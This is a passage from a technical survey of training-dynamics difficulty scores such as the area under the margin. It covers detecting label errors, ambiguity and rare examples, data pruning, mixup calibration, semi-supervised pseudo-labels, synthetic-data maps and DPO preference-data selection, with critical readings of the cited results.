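How low an example scores is only a weak clue to the cause. Obvious labelling errors tend to have the lowest AUMs, and disputed and rare examples tend to score somewhat higher. But an uncommon dog that looks like a cat can score as low as a cat labelled DOG, so the clue is often wrong for the examples that matter most.

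### Thirteen scores and eight kinds of hard example

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* introduced H-CAT, a benchmark that creates hard examples of known kinds and measures how well different scores find them.

| Family | Kind | How H-CAT creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Uniform | Draws a wrong label evenly from the other classes |
| Mislabelled | Asymmetric | Makes some wrong labels likelier than others for each class |
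| Mislabelled | Instance-dependent | Uses labels that people would plausibly confuse, such as 7 for a handwritten 1 |
| Outlier | Near, noise | Adds random noise to the image |
| Outlier | Near, texture | Changes the texture by edge detection and smoothing |
| Outlier | Far | Puts CIFAR-10 photographs among the MNIST digits, or the reverse |
| Atypical | Shifted | Moves the image so that part of it is cut off |
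| Atypical | Magnified | Enlarges the image twofold |

Each experiment makes part of MNIST or CIFAR-10 hard in one of these ways, trains one of two networks and ranks the examples by each score. With 13 scores, three random seeds and several proportions of hard examples, this comes to more than 14,000 combinations. The main measure is average precision, which is high when the hard examples come first in the ranking.

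AUM, data maps and Data-IQ consistently did best. Uniform label errors and far outliers were much easier to find than instance-dependent errors and atypical images. All the scores did worse as the share of hard examples approached half. The differences between scores of the same type weren't statistically significant, so practitioners can choose whichever is most convenient. AUM and the probability-based scores gave some of the most repeatable rankings. The conclusions were similar on chest X-rays whose labels several radiologists had checked.

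Two of the three top places, those of data maps and Data-IQ, are one result, because H-CAT computes the same score for both on hard examples: the average probability of the gold label. Two of the benchmark's three authors also helped create Data-IQ, though that can't explain why AUM did equally well.

In H-CAT's tutorial code, instance-dependent errors depend less on the individual example than their name suggests. Each class has a fixed list of one or two replacement labels, which makes this a kind of asymmetric noise. For the digits 0 and 4, the list contains only the correct digit. If the benchmark used the same lists and counted these digits as mislabelled, about a fifth of the labels it treated as errors were correct, and that alone would lower every method's score.

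The atypical images are also a loose stand-in for rare ones. H-CAT altered between 5% and 25% of the images, all in the same way, so a network had thousands of shifted images to learn from, while a dataset might contain only three images of an uncommon breed.

A bigger limit is that most experiments contain only one kind of hard example. They show that AUM can separate either mislabelled or atypical images from ordinary ones, but they don't show that it can separate mislabelled images from atypical ones. The better a score is at finding every kind of hard example, the less you can infer from a low value about its cause. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* acknowledges that H-CAT can't identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains. It recommends filtering out outliers and keeping atypical examples, which requires some other way to tell them apart.

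### Forgetting on the second half of the data

Maini and colleagues look for such a difference after the network has memorised its training examples. They split the training set at random into two halves and train on the first until the network classifies all of it correctly, then continue training the same network on the second half alone. The learning time of an example in the first half is the epoch after which the network classifies it correctly for the rest of the first stage. Its forgetting time is the epoch of the second stage after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

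The earlier toy model shows why this can work. At epoch 7 it had just memorised the bird labelled DOG, with a margin of 0.12. Suppose training continues on ten new birds, again with nine labelled BIRD and one labelled DOG. The old photograph's private weight no longer changes, while the weight shared by all birds keeps rising. After six epochs the shared weight outweighs the private one, and the model predicts BIRD for the old photograph again. If all ten new birds have correct labels, this takes one epoch. The rare dog's margin depends only on its private weight, which the new photographs don't affect, so it stays at 1.24.

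Maini and colleagues prove something similar for linear models with many more weights than examples. At some stage of training, the model no longer predicts the wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. With unlimited training it forgets the rare example too, but not what they call complex examples, which belong to common groups that are harder to classify. The proof assumes that the second half contains no mislabelled or rare examples and that different groups share no features.

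The main experiments use several image datasets with 10% of the labels changed. The table gives the AUC for finding the changed labels. Confidence and correctness come from the first stage and are essentially the data-map measures.

| Dataset | Confidence | Correctness | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting times combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.786 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
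| CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

The paper says that forgetting time beats the existing measures on every dataset, but in its own figures this is true only for Imagenette. Confidence does better on CIFAR-10, and correctness does better on the other three. The main evidence for forgetting time is in the last column, where combining it with learning time gives the best or joint-best result on every dataset. The comparison didn't include AUM.

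Maini and colleagues ran two further experiments that bear more directly on the causes. In the first, they built a dataset of 20 broad classes, each made up of five subgroups of 32 to 500 images. An image's learning time depended strongly on the size of its subgroup, but its forgetting time hardly did. In the second, they mixed MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and changed 10% of the labels. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as the mislabelled images, but it forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner.

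In a third experiment, however, a network learned to tell horses from aeroplanes, and the first images it forgot included unusual but correctly labelled ones, such as horses against the sky and aeroplanes on green backgrounds. The network had apparently been relying on the background, so training on ordinary aeroplanes in the second half made it more likely to label any picture with a blue background AEROPLANE. The uncommon dog that looks like a cat has the same problem. Forgetting time can separate rare examples from mislabelled ones only if the rare ones don't resemble another class.

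The method also takes more work than reading an existing log. One run scores only half the data, so scoring the rest requires a second run with the halves swapped. The second stage also needs a suitable learning rate, because a large network forgets nothing if the rate is too low and may forget almost everything if it is too high. With reasonable settings, forgetting times had a correlation of 0.81 between runs, compared with 0.52 for learning times.

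### When more than one label is right

Many datasets have labels from several people for each image, and their disagreement is direct evidence of ambiguity. Lefort and colleagues use this evidence in weighted AUM, their weighted average of the AUMs for each person's label. The weight for worker $j$ on image $x$ is

$$s^{(j)}(x) = \sum_k \pi^{(j)}_{kk}\, p_k(x),$$

where $\pi^{(j)}_{kk}$ is the worker's estimated accuracy on class $k$ and $p_k(x)$ is the network's final probability for that class. Suppose a worker is right about 90% of cats and 60% of deer, and the network gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat and 30% of being a deer. The weight is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81.

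Lefort and colleagues' margin subtracts the second-largest probability overall, which can hide wrong labels but suits this task. Suppose one worker answers CAT, another answers DEER, and both have the same weight. If the network gives CAT 0.90 and DEER 0.08, the margins are 0.82 and 0, which average 0.41. If it gives them 0.50 and 0.48, the average is only 0.01. With the usual subtraction, the two margins would cancel in both cases and average 0. Their margin can therefore distinguish a clear picture with one mistaken answer from a confusing picture.

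The entropy of the answers is a simpler measure of ambiguity, and it is high when people split evenly. On CIFAR-10H, with about 50 answers per image, entropy and weighted AUM ranked the images similarly. Entropy was of little use on LabelMe and Music, which have few answers per item, because an item with a single answer has zero entropy however confusing it is. Weighted AUM can still provide some information about such an item, drawn from similar ones.

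None of this shows whether the people who disagreed were mistaken. To find out, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, took 500 sentence pairs from MultiNLI on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four new annotators gave each pair one or more labels and wrote a sentence explaining each choice. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it approved their own explanation. Of the 878 labels, 129 were errors by this rule, which leaves an average of 1.5 valid labels per pair.

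It can be hard to tell a wrong label from a reasonable one, as one pair shows. The first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators used all three labels. Those who had chosen entailment and contradiction, one annotator each, both changed their minds, which left only neutral. Yet two of the other annotators had found the explanation for contradiction reasonable.

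Weber-Genzel and colleagues then ranked the 878 labels by how likely each was to be an error. They drew the data map with DistilRoBERTa, trained on the same 500 pairs. In the last column, the labels are ranked by the number of annotators who chose them, and the method only breaks ties.

| Method | Average precision alone, % | Average precision as tie-breaker, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | – |
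| Variability | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| Confidence | 22.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Number of annotators who chose the label | 40.8 | – |
| Number of approvals from other annotators | 46.5 | 47.8 |

By themselves, the data-map measures were only slightly better than chance. About 24 of the 100 labels with the lowest confidence were errors. Roughly half were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid answer, so low confidence picked out disagreement more often than mistakes. The rest were the only valid label for their pair.

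The tie-breaking result is more encouraging. Confidence raised average precision from 40.8% to 50.4%, more than GPT-4 did, even though GPT-4 was also given the written explanations. Confidence evidently contains information that the annotator count doesn't, so both are worth using when a dataset has several labels per example.

The test is hard because every pair was already disputed and 500 pairs are very few for training a network. It didn't include AUM, but AUM would probably have ranked the labels much as confidence did. A model that may accept several labels presumably makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each, and with two options AUM is the average log-odds. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same annotations to estimate how difficult each pair is, separately from lasting differences between annotators. The two can't be separated using a training log when each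 example has only one label.

A different approach ignores the label and measures how stable the prediction is. In *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) train 25 decision trees on random resamples of the data, then apply each tree to the point in question and to 99 artificial points close to it. One score measures how much the trees agree with one another, and the other measures how consistent each tree's predictions are across the neighbouring points. If the trees agree but their predictions change from one neighbour to the next, the point lies near a boundary that all the trees place similarly. If each tree is consistent but the trees disagree, more labelled data from that region may help. If both scores are low, one possible cause is label noise.

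On a dataset of wine ratings, the middle scores of 5, 6 and 7 were ambiguous by this measure and the extremes of 3 and 9 weren't, as one would expect of human tasters. When Singh and colleagues let a classifier decline to answer on ambiguous points, the method did about as well as existing ones. They compared it with agreement between the trees, entropy and random choice, but not with any method based on training dynamics.

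Their method scores new inputs, so it can't detect a wrong label by itself. An obvious bird labelled DOG would get a steady prediction of BIRD. This could make the method useful alongside AUM. When an example has a low AUM, a steady prediction of another class suggests a wrong label, and unstable predictions suggest ambiguity. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and it would also fail on a rare dog that every model takes for a cat.

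### Errors that nobody planted

*CleanPatrick* catalogues the problems already present in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin photographs with 114 diagnoses. 933 medical crowd workers gave almost half a million answers to yes-or-no questions about the images. To find label errors, they judged whether the diagnosis was *clearly* wrong, so unlikely but possible diagnoses didn't count. By this standard, 32% of the images have a wrong label. Another 4%, such as pictures of laboratory equipment, don't belong in the collection, and 21% are near-duplicates.

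The best method for finding the label errors, SelfClean, reached an AUC of only 0.58. Confident learning scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. At most 35% of the 100 images that each method ranked most suspicious had wrong labels, which is not much better than chance. *CleanPatrick* tested neither AUM nor data maps. AUM has done well on skin photographs with planted errors, but these results are a reason to doubt that it would do as well on real errors.

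The reference answers are uncertain too. Three dermatologists checked 400 images for label errors and often disagreed. Their majority verdict matched the crowd's on 67%, compared with 96% for off-topic pictures and near-duplicates. The sample deliberately included cases on which the crowd was unsure, so agreement may be higher across the whole dataset. Still, some of the detectors' apparent mistakes are probably errors in the reference answers.

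Foreign images were easier to find. General-purpose anomaly detectors, which look for unusual images and ignore the diagnosis, reached an AUC of about 0.77. This suggests checking separately for foreign images before interpreting low AUMs, since that removes one of the four causes.

### What deletion does to rare examples

A user who deletes low-scoring examples may lose much of a small group without noticing. Suppose a dataset has 9,800 correctly labelled examples of common kinds and 200 of a rare kind, and a filter wrongly flags 4% of the common ones and 40% of the rare ones. Deleting the flagged examples removes 472 good ones, which is only 4.7% of the total but includes 80 of the 200 rare examples.

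There is some evidence that this happens. Maini and colleagues removed from CIFAR-10 the examples that a network had learned last, and a new network trained on the rest lost more accuracy than one trained after random removal. Removing the examples that the network forgot first did less harm than random removal, and with noisy labels it improved accuracy. Examples learned late tend to have low AUMs, although the two properties aren't the same. In the experiment with subgroups, the small subgroups took longest to learn.

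More direct evidence comes from tabular data rather than images. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* applies AUM to gradient boosting, which builds a classifier from a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model has a score for every class after each new tree, so boosting rounds can replace epochs. The study averages margins over five rounds and flags every row with an AUM below zero. It also tests a filter based on confidence and correctness. To compare the methods, the study changes between 10% and 30% of the labels in a fixed pattern and measures how often each method correctly judges whether a label is wrong. The last column is added here for comparison.

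| Dataset and noise rate | AUM, % | Confidence and correctness, % | Flagging nothing, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 10% | 99.7 | 93.3 | 90 |
| Adult, 30% | 98.5 | 98.4 | 70 |
| Covertype, 10% | 80.9 | 83.1 | 90 |
| Covertype, 30% | 79.6 | 81.0 | 70 |
| Breast Cancer, 10% | 90.3 | 92.1 | 90 |
| Breast Cancer, 30% | 72.1 | 85.3 | 70 |

On Breast Cancer, AUM barely beat a method that flags nothing, although the results look respectable. On Covertype with 10% noise, both methods did worse than flagging nothing.

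The figures for Adult are surprisingly high. That dataset has two classes, so an AUM threshold of zero correctly identifies a label as clean or wrong almost exactly when the model scores the true class higher. Detection accuracy should therefore be close to the model's accuracy, which was only 86% on test data. The figures may be high because the study measured detection after removing the first batch of flagged rows. The abstract's claim of more than 99% at every noise rate also conflicts with the 98.5% in the table.

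Covertype is the important dataset for rare classes because its seven classes differ greatly in size. The next table shows test results after training with 30% noise. Recall is the share of a class's examples that the model classifies correctly. The study must have given each class equal weight when averaging recall, since weighting by class size would make it equal to accuracy.

| Treatment of flagged rows | Accuracy, % | Recall, % |
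|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 62.4 |
| Removal, AUM | 74.4 | 58.7 |
| Relabelling, AUM | 73.8 | 56.2 |
| Removal, confidence and correctness | 72.6 | 53.0 |

Every treatment reduced accuracy, and recall fell further each time, which implies that the small classes suffered most. The filter based on confidence and correctness lowered accuracy by 4.3 points and recall by 9.5. About 42% of the rows AUM first flagged had correct labels. Relabelling did more damage than removal, probably because it turned correct labels into wrong ones.

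These are single runs on one imbalanced dataset, and a threshold of zero is cruder than one set with threshold samples. The size of the loss may therefore not carry over to other uses of AUM, but the risk probably does. On another dataset, *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* found that the model usually did best when fewer rows were treated than had wrong labels, and recommends treating fewer as a precaution.

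Counting the flagged examples in each class is an easy check before deleting anything. If a small class would lose a much larger share than the others, someone should look at those examples first. The count won't show whether a rare breed within a large class such as DOG is flagged unusually often, because the labels don't record the breed. A person has to look at a sample of the flagged photographs to find that out.

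## Using the groups to select, mix and check training data

Users discard the examples with the lowest AUMs when they clean a dataset, but often keep only those examples when they want a smaller one, reasoning that a network has little left to learn from easy images. Researchers call this second practice data pruning, and the pruning rate is the share of the training set that they discard.

### Keeping only the hardest examples

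Pruning by AUM works at low pruning rates but fails badly at high ones. In *Coverage-Centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) ranked the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 by AUM, kept those with the lowest values and trained a new ResNet-18 on them. Every network got the same number of updates, regardless of how many images were kept. They propose coverage-centric selection to fix the failure at high pruning rates. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Training on the full dataset gives 95.2%.

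| Pruning rate | Random choice | Lowest AUM | Coverage-centric selection with AUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 95.3 | 94.9 |
| 70% | 90.9 | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 88.0 | 57.8 | 90.9 |
| 90% | 79.0 | 28.1 | 86.1 |

Pruning 30% of the images removes the 15,000 easiest but leaves many easy ones among the other 35,000, so the network can still learn what an ordinary dog looks like. Pruning 90% leaves only the hardest tenth, which includes no ordinary dogs. In the extreme case, keeping only the lowest-AUM photograph from the earlier toy model with ten birds leaves the bird labelled DOG, and a network trained on that photograph would classify every new bird as a dog.

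Pruning also raises the share of wrong labels in the training set. Pleiss and colleagues' threshold flagged 3.0% of CIFAR-10 as probably mislabeled. If those images are at the bottom of this ranking and are kept, they make up about 4% of the training set after 30% of the data is pruned, and 30% of it after 90% is pruned.

The collapse comes at lower pruning rates on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, training on the lowest-AUM half gives 67.4% accuracy, against 71.1% for a random half. At a pruning rate of 90%, the accuracies are 8.8% for AUM and 44.8% for random choice. On ImageNet, where each figure comes from a single run, they are 9.9% and 52.3% at the same rate. Even at the low rate of 30%, AUM beats random choice on ImageNet by only 0.4 points.

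One passage in the paper says that AUM selection keeps the examples with the *highest* AUMs and that a large AUM indicates difficulty. This must be a mistake, since the rest of the paper treats examples with low AUMs as difficult and the accuracies are consistent only with that reading.

Zheng and colleagues blame the collapse on poor coverage. To measure coverage, they take each test image $x$, find the nearest image in the kept set $S$, and average the distances:

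$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\min_{x' \in S} d(x, x')\Bigr]$$

The distance $d$ compares the two images' activations in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on the full dataset. At a pruning rate of 30%, the average distance is 0.496 for both AUM and random choice. At 90%, it is 0.646 for AUM and 0.589 for random choice, so test images are on average further from the nearest remaining training image after AUM pruning. Easy images tend to lie in crowded regions, where each one is close to many test images, and AUM pruning removes images from those regions first.

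But coverage can't be the only cause. The lowest-AUM fifth of CIFAR-10 has an average distance of 0.586, almost the same as a random tenth, yet training on it gives 57.8% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for the random tenth. The wrong and misleading labels in the low-AUM set probably explain much of the difference. The paper also proves a bound on the loss over the full dataset, but the bound has no term for the loss on images that the kept set fails to cover, so it is better read as motivation than as a guarantee.

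### Sampling across the whole range of scores

Coverage-centric selection still ranks examples by AUM but no longer keeps only one end of the ranking. It selects 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as follows.

1. Discard a share β of the images, starting with the hardest. With β at 30%, that removes 15,000 and leaves 35,000.
2. Divide the range of the remaining AUMs into 50 bands of equal width. Some bands will contain thousands of images and others only a few.
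3. Share the 5,000 places equally, which gives each band 100.
4. Start with the band that has the fewest images. If it has fewer than its share, keep them all and divide the unused places among the other bands. Otherwise, draw its share at random. Continue with the next smallest band until none are left.

Suppose there are 900 places to fill from only three bands, which contain 20, 500 and 4,000 images. Each band starts with 300 places. The first band uses 20 of them, which leaves 880 for the other two, or 440 each. The method therefore keeps all of the first band, 88% of the second and 11% of the third. Easy images in the crowded bands still get places, but unusual images get far more than they would under random selection.

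With AUM as the score, this method raises accuracy at a 90% pruning rate from 28.1% to 86.1%. Ranking by forgetting counts instead gives 85.7%, the figure in the paper's summary, and EL2N gives 86.7%, so the choice of score makes little difference here. At the same pruning rate, the method reaches 55.0% on CIFAR-100 and 57.4% on ImageNet.

Both parts of the method are necessary. In a test that scored images by forgetting counts and pruned 90% of them, sampling across bands without dropping the hardest images gave 59.4% accuracy. Only dropping the hardest images gave 80.6%, slightly better than random choice. When 80% were pruned, each part alone did worse than random choice, but the two together beat it by three percentage points.

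The best value of β rises with the pruning rate:

| Pruning rate | Best β, CIFAR-10 | Best β, CIFAR-100 | Best β, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

At a pruning rate of 90%, selecting the images with the lowest AUM keeps the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10. The best version of the remedy discards those images and the next hardest 20%, so the two training sets share no images. When the training set is limited to 5,000 images, even many correctly labelled hard images are apparently less useful than ordinary ones.

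β has to be found by trial and error. Zheng and colleagues tried values in steps of ten percentage points, and each value requires another training run. The printed algorithm limits β to the share of data kept, which would be 10% here. Their own best settings break that limit, and the pruning rate is presumably the limit they meant. The number of bands matters much less, as long as there are plenty of them.

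The method also needs a full training run to compute the AUMs, so it saves compute only if people reuse the selected set. There is some evidence that a set selected with one model can be used to train another. At a pruning rate of 90%, a ResNet-50 trained on images selected with a ResNet-18's forgetting counts reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for randomly chosen images.

The rival methods in these tests date from 2018 to 2023, so the results don't establish that coverage-centric selection is still the best option. Its diagnosis of poor coverage has more recent support. In Pandia and colleagues' 2026 experiments, small subsets of highly variable examples ruined the fine-tuning of language models, and poor coverage again appeared to be the cause.

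### Blending easy and hard examples

Park and Caragea keep both ends of the AUM ranking and blend them to improve a language model's calibration. To measure the mismatch between predicted probabilities and accuracy, they sort the predictions into ten bins by the probability of the predicted class and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

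$n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of the bin's predictions that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average probability. If the predictions in a bin have an average probability of 95% and 90% of them are correct, the bin contributes an error of five points, weighted by the bin's share of all predictions.

The blending technique is called mixup. It makes a new training example from two existing ones, with a mixing ratio $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

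$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.8, blending a contradiction pair with a neutral pair gives an example whose target is 80% contradiction and 20% neutral. Training on such targets makes the model less likely to give its chosen answer a probability near 100%. Park and Caragea blend the model's internal representations of the sentences, because the sentences themselves can't be averaged word by word.

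Ordinary mixup pairs examples at random. This method pairs each example with two from the other side of the median AUM, so every blend combines an easier example with a harder one. One partner is the most similar example in that half and the other is the least similar. The original example carries 80% of the weight in the loss and each blend 10%.

The "saliency" measure of similarity is cruder than its name suggests, because it compares only the absolute slope of the loss with respect to each class's logit. With two classes, an example's two values are always equal, so all examples count as perfectly similar and the measure gives no basis for choosing partners. It should therefore work no better than random selection on QQP, a dataset of paired Quora questions. Yet switching to random partners raised BERT's calibration error there from 1.70 to 5.97. Either the code computes something different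 from the published definition, or these figures are noisy.

The next table gives BERT's calibration error in percentage points. All the models were trained on SNLI, so MultiNLI tests them on unfamiliar kinds of text. Temperature scaling, applied after training, divides all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out data.

| Training | SNLI | SNLI, temperature scaling | MultiNLI | MultiNLI, temperature scaling |
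|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.09 | 3.61 |
| Ordinary mixup | 7.73 | 3.18 | 19.51 | 3.56 |
| AUM-guided mixup | 1.29 | 0.77 | 2.73 | 3.50 |

AUM-guided mixup roughly halves the calibration error on SNLI and cuts it by more than half on MultiNLI, while changing accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. Ordinary mixup makes calibration much worse, so it evidently matters which examples are mixed.

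But temperature scaling is far simpler and reduces calibration error nearly as much. It lowers an ordinary model's error on SNLI to 1.14, slightly below that of AUM-guided mixup alone. On MultiNLI, when both models use temperature scaling, their errors differ by only 0.11 points, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.7 over five runs.

To test whether AUM itself helps, Park and Caragea divided the training set into two random halves and kept the rest of the method unchanged. They used the version with label smoothing, which moves a little of each target's probability to the other classes.

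| Model and split | SNLI | SNLI, temperature scaling | MultiNLI | MultiNLI, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AUM | 1.85 | 1.05 | 2.26 | 1.70 |
| BERT, random | 2.74 | 0.95 | 7.74 | 1.68 |
| RoBERTa, AUM | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| RoBERTa, random | 5.18 | 2.25 | 11.29 | 5.75 |

Without temperature scaling, the AUM split is better every time, and by a wide margin on MultiNLI. With temperature scaling, the advantage disappears for BERT but remains for RoBERTa. Splitting by AUM therefore helps, though the benefit may be small for someone who can use temperature scaling. The ablation doesn't include a split by another difficulty score, such as confidence, which might work just as well.

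### Filtering a network's own guesses

AUM needs a gold label, but MarginMatch (Sosea and Caragea) uses the same average to assess labels that a network guesses for unlabelled images. Guessed labels are risky because the network can train on its own mistakes and become more certain of them.

Since the network's guess can change, the program keeps a running average of the margin for every class. Suppose an image's margin for AEROPLANE is −2 in each of eight passes, while the network predicts BIRD, and 3 in the next two, when it predicts AEROPLANE. The average margin for AEROPLANE is still −1, although the network now predicts that class with fair confidence. A new guess has to last for some time before its average margin becomes reasonably high.

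The threshold comes from a made-up class and starts so low that every image passes. The program recalculates it after each pass over the unlabelled data, so it changes as the network trains, whereas Pleiss and colleagues calculate theirs once at the end. The network must also be confident enough in its current prediction, but this test, taken from FlexMatch, is more lenient for classes the network has barely learned.

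Sosea and Caragea illustrate the difference with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird that resembles an aeroplane. FlexMatch accepted AEROPLANE as its label after 3,000 iterations and kept training on that wrong label until the end. In MarginMatch, the average margin for AEROPLANE never rose above the threshold, and the network later learned to classify the image as BIRD.

The gain over FlexMatch was smaller on large datasets than on CIFAR-100. With a tenth of ImageNet's labels, the error fell from 42.0% for FlexMatch to 41.1%, and on WebVision it fell from 43.9% to 43.1%.

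AUM's plain average over all of training works poorly here. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, its error is 39.7%, hardly better than FlexMatch's 40.0%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, its error is 18.5%, against FlexMatch's 8.2%. A moving average that gives older margins less weight reduces the error to 37.0% on CIFAR-100 and 3.8% on SVHN. Early margins are useful in AUM because they show what the network learned from thousands of correctly labelled neighbours. A network with four labels per class has learned almost nothing at that stage, and training then continues for about 9,000 passes over the unlabelled data.

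The printed formula is nearly a plain average, so it can't produce such different results. But the paper also states that a margin's weight falls to 0.55 after 200 epochs and 0.05 after 1,000, which matches $0.997^{200}$ and $0.997^{1000}$. The program therefore probably multiplies the old average by 0.997 each epoch.

Most of the benefit seems to come from using the network's history, and less from using the margin. When Sosea and Caragea replaced the margin with the predicted probability and kept the moving average, the error rose from 37.0% to 38.7% on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, and stayed at 4.9% on CIFAR-10.

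### Data maps of model-written datasets

A data map can also describe training data that a language model has written. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* compares such data with human datasets on four tasks:

- rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale (SST-5);
- choosing all the emotions that a Twitter post expresses;
- labelling each word's part of speech;
- parsing, which means linking each word to the word it depends on.

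Six open models generated the synthetic data: Qwen-3 8B, Llama-3.1 8B, Olmo-3 7B and three sizes of Gemma-3. The probabilities for each dataset's map came from RoBERTa trained on that dataset.

Only the sentiment task has a single label per example, so for the other tasks the study averages the probabilities of each example's gold labels. If one of an example's two labels becomes more probable while the other becomes less probable, the average hardly changes and variability stays low. The map of the human emotion data lacks the usual arch, which the study attributes to this averaging. The variability of that dataset is therefore not comparable with that of a single-label dataset.

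For sentiment and parts of speech, the maps of Gemma 27B's synthetic data were much like those of the human data. The model produced no hard-to-learn examples for emotions. It also produced no easy examples for parsing, most likely because the parses were poor. About 28% of the word links in the models' parses had to be repaired to form valid trees. In general, the synthetic sentiment and emotion data were easier to learn than the human data.

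The study tested four kinds of prompt, from a bare task description to an explicit request for ambiguous examples. None consistently affected the maps. Differences between the models that generated the data mattered more, which suggests that asking for harder examples is an unreliable way to get them.

A realistic map doesn't guarantee useful data. Llama's sentiment data had a map close to the human one, yet a classifier trained on it scored 40.7% on human-written test reviews, compared with 58.1% after training on the human dataset. Classifiers trained on the other models' full sentiment datasets scored between 38.3% and 43.0%. A map records how easily a network fits the labels it is given, and a network can easily fit reviews that are unlike the ones people write. Someone who checks synthetic data with a map still needs to test it on human data.

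Selecting a third of each dataset gave mixed results. For synthetic data, the third with the highest correctness tended to do best, especially on tests from another source. The third with the highest confidence was generally weak for synthetic data but remained useful for human data. After training on some of the synthetic thirds, the sentiment classifier scored 20.0% on Yelp reviews, the score expected from guessing among five classes. Changing the network used to make the map shifted synthetic examples more systematically than human ones, so a selection made with one network may work less well for another.

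### Why AUM doesn't fit text generation

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. One could compute a margin for each token of a reference answer, but the strongest rival may belong to another good answer. If the reference is "Paris is the capital of France" and the model scores "The" above "Paris" as the first token, as in "The capital of France is Paris", the first margin is negative even though nothing is wrong with the label or the model. In classification, each example has one right class, at least in principle, so a strong rival can be treated as evidence of a problem when using AUM.

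The link between AUM and confidence also weakens as the number of competing labels or tokens grows. The largest possible gap between the margin and the gold label's log-odds is 2.2 with ten classes, but 11.5 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The probability of a whole answer also shrinks with length, so fifty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give the answer a probability of only 0.08. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length but still penalises a good paraphrase.

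Fine-tuning a language model often takes only one to three epochs. After a single epoch, AUM is based on a single margin and variability is zero for every example. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program grades them, so there may be no reference text to compute a margin from. Researchers in these areas use other measures of difficulty.

### Validation loss for preference data

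Developers often fine-tune language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, commonly using direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measure the difficulty of a pair by its validation loss, the DPO loss of a model that didn't train on it. They split the data randomly in half, train a model on each half and use it to score the other half. They do this three times and average the results.

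The loss has a familiar form. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it is

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-M}\bigr), \qquad M = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's probability, $\pi_0$ is the probability before preference training, and β is a constant unrelated to the β in data pruning. $M$ is analogous to the margin between two classes, but it differs from AUM because it comes from held-out models at the end of training and is not averaged over epochs. Gao and colleagues also recorded the training step after which a model reliably favoured the preferred response. This step's average had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average validation loss.

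Across four models and two datasets, performance fell when training included the hardest pairs, those with the highest validation loss. On the larger dataset, UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of the pairs and presented them from easy to hard. Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test rose from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Some of this gain comes from longer answers, which the judge in such tests tends to favour. With a correction for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points.

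Wrong labels seem unlikely to be the main cause. Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help. That is weak evidence, because if 30% of those pairs were mislabelled, swapping them all would leave 70% wrong. They also used a separate reward model to decide which pairs to swap, which raised Mistral's win rate only from 12.5% to 13.1%. This more selective test is stronger evidence, unless the reward model misses most of the wrong labels.

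Gao and colleagues argue instead that the hardest pairs exceed the model's abilities. Across three sizes of Qwen-2.5, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the 3B model to 81% for the 14B model. They estimated these shares from curves fitted to scattered results, so the trend is more credible than the exact values. Difficulty scores from the 3B model also helped the 7B model, though less than the 7B model's own scores did. All of these results are for DPO and may not apply to other kinds of preference training.

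### Success rates in reinforcement learning

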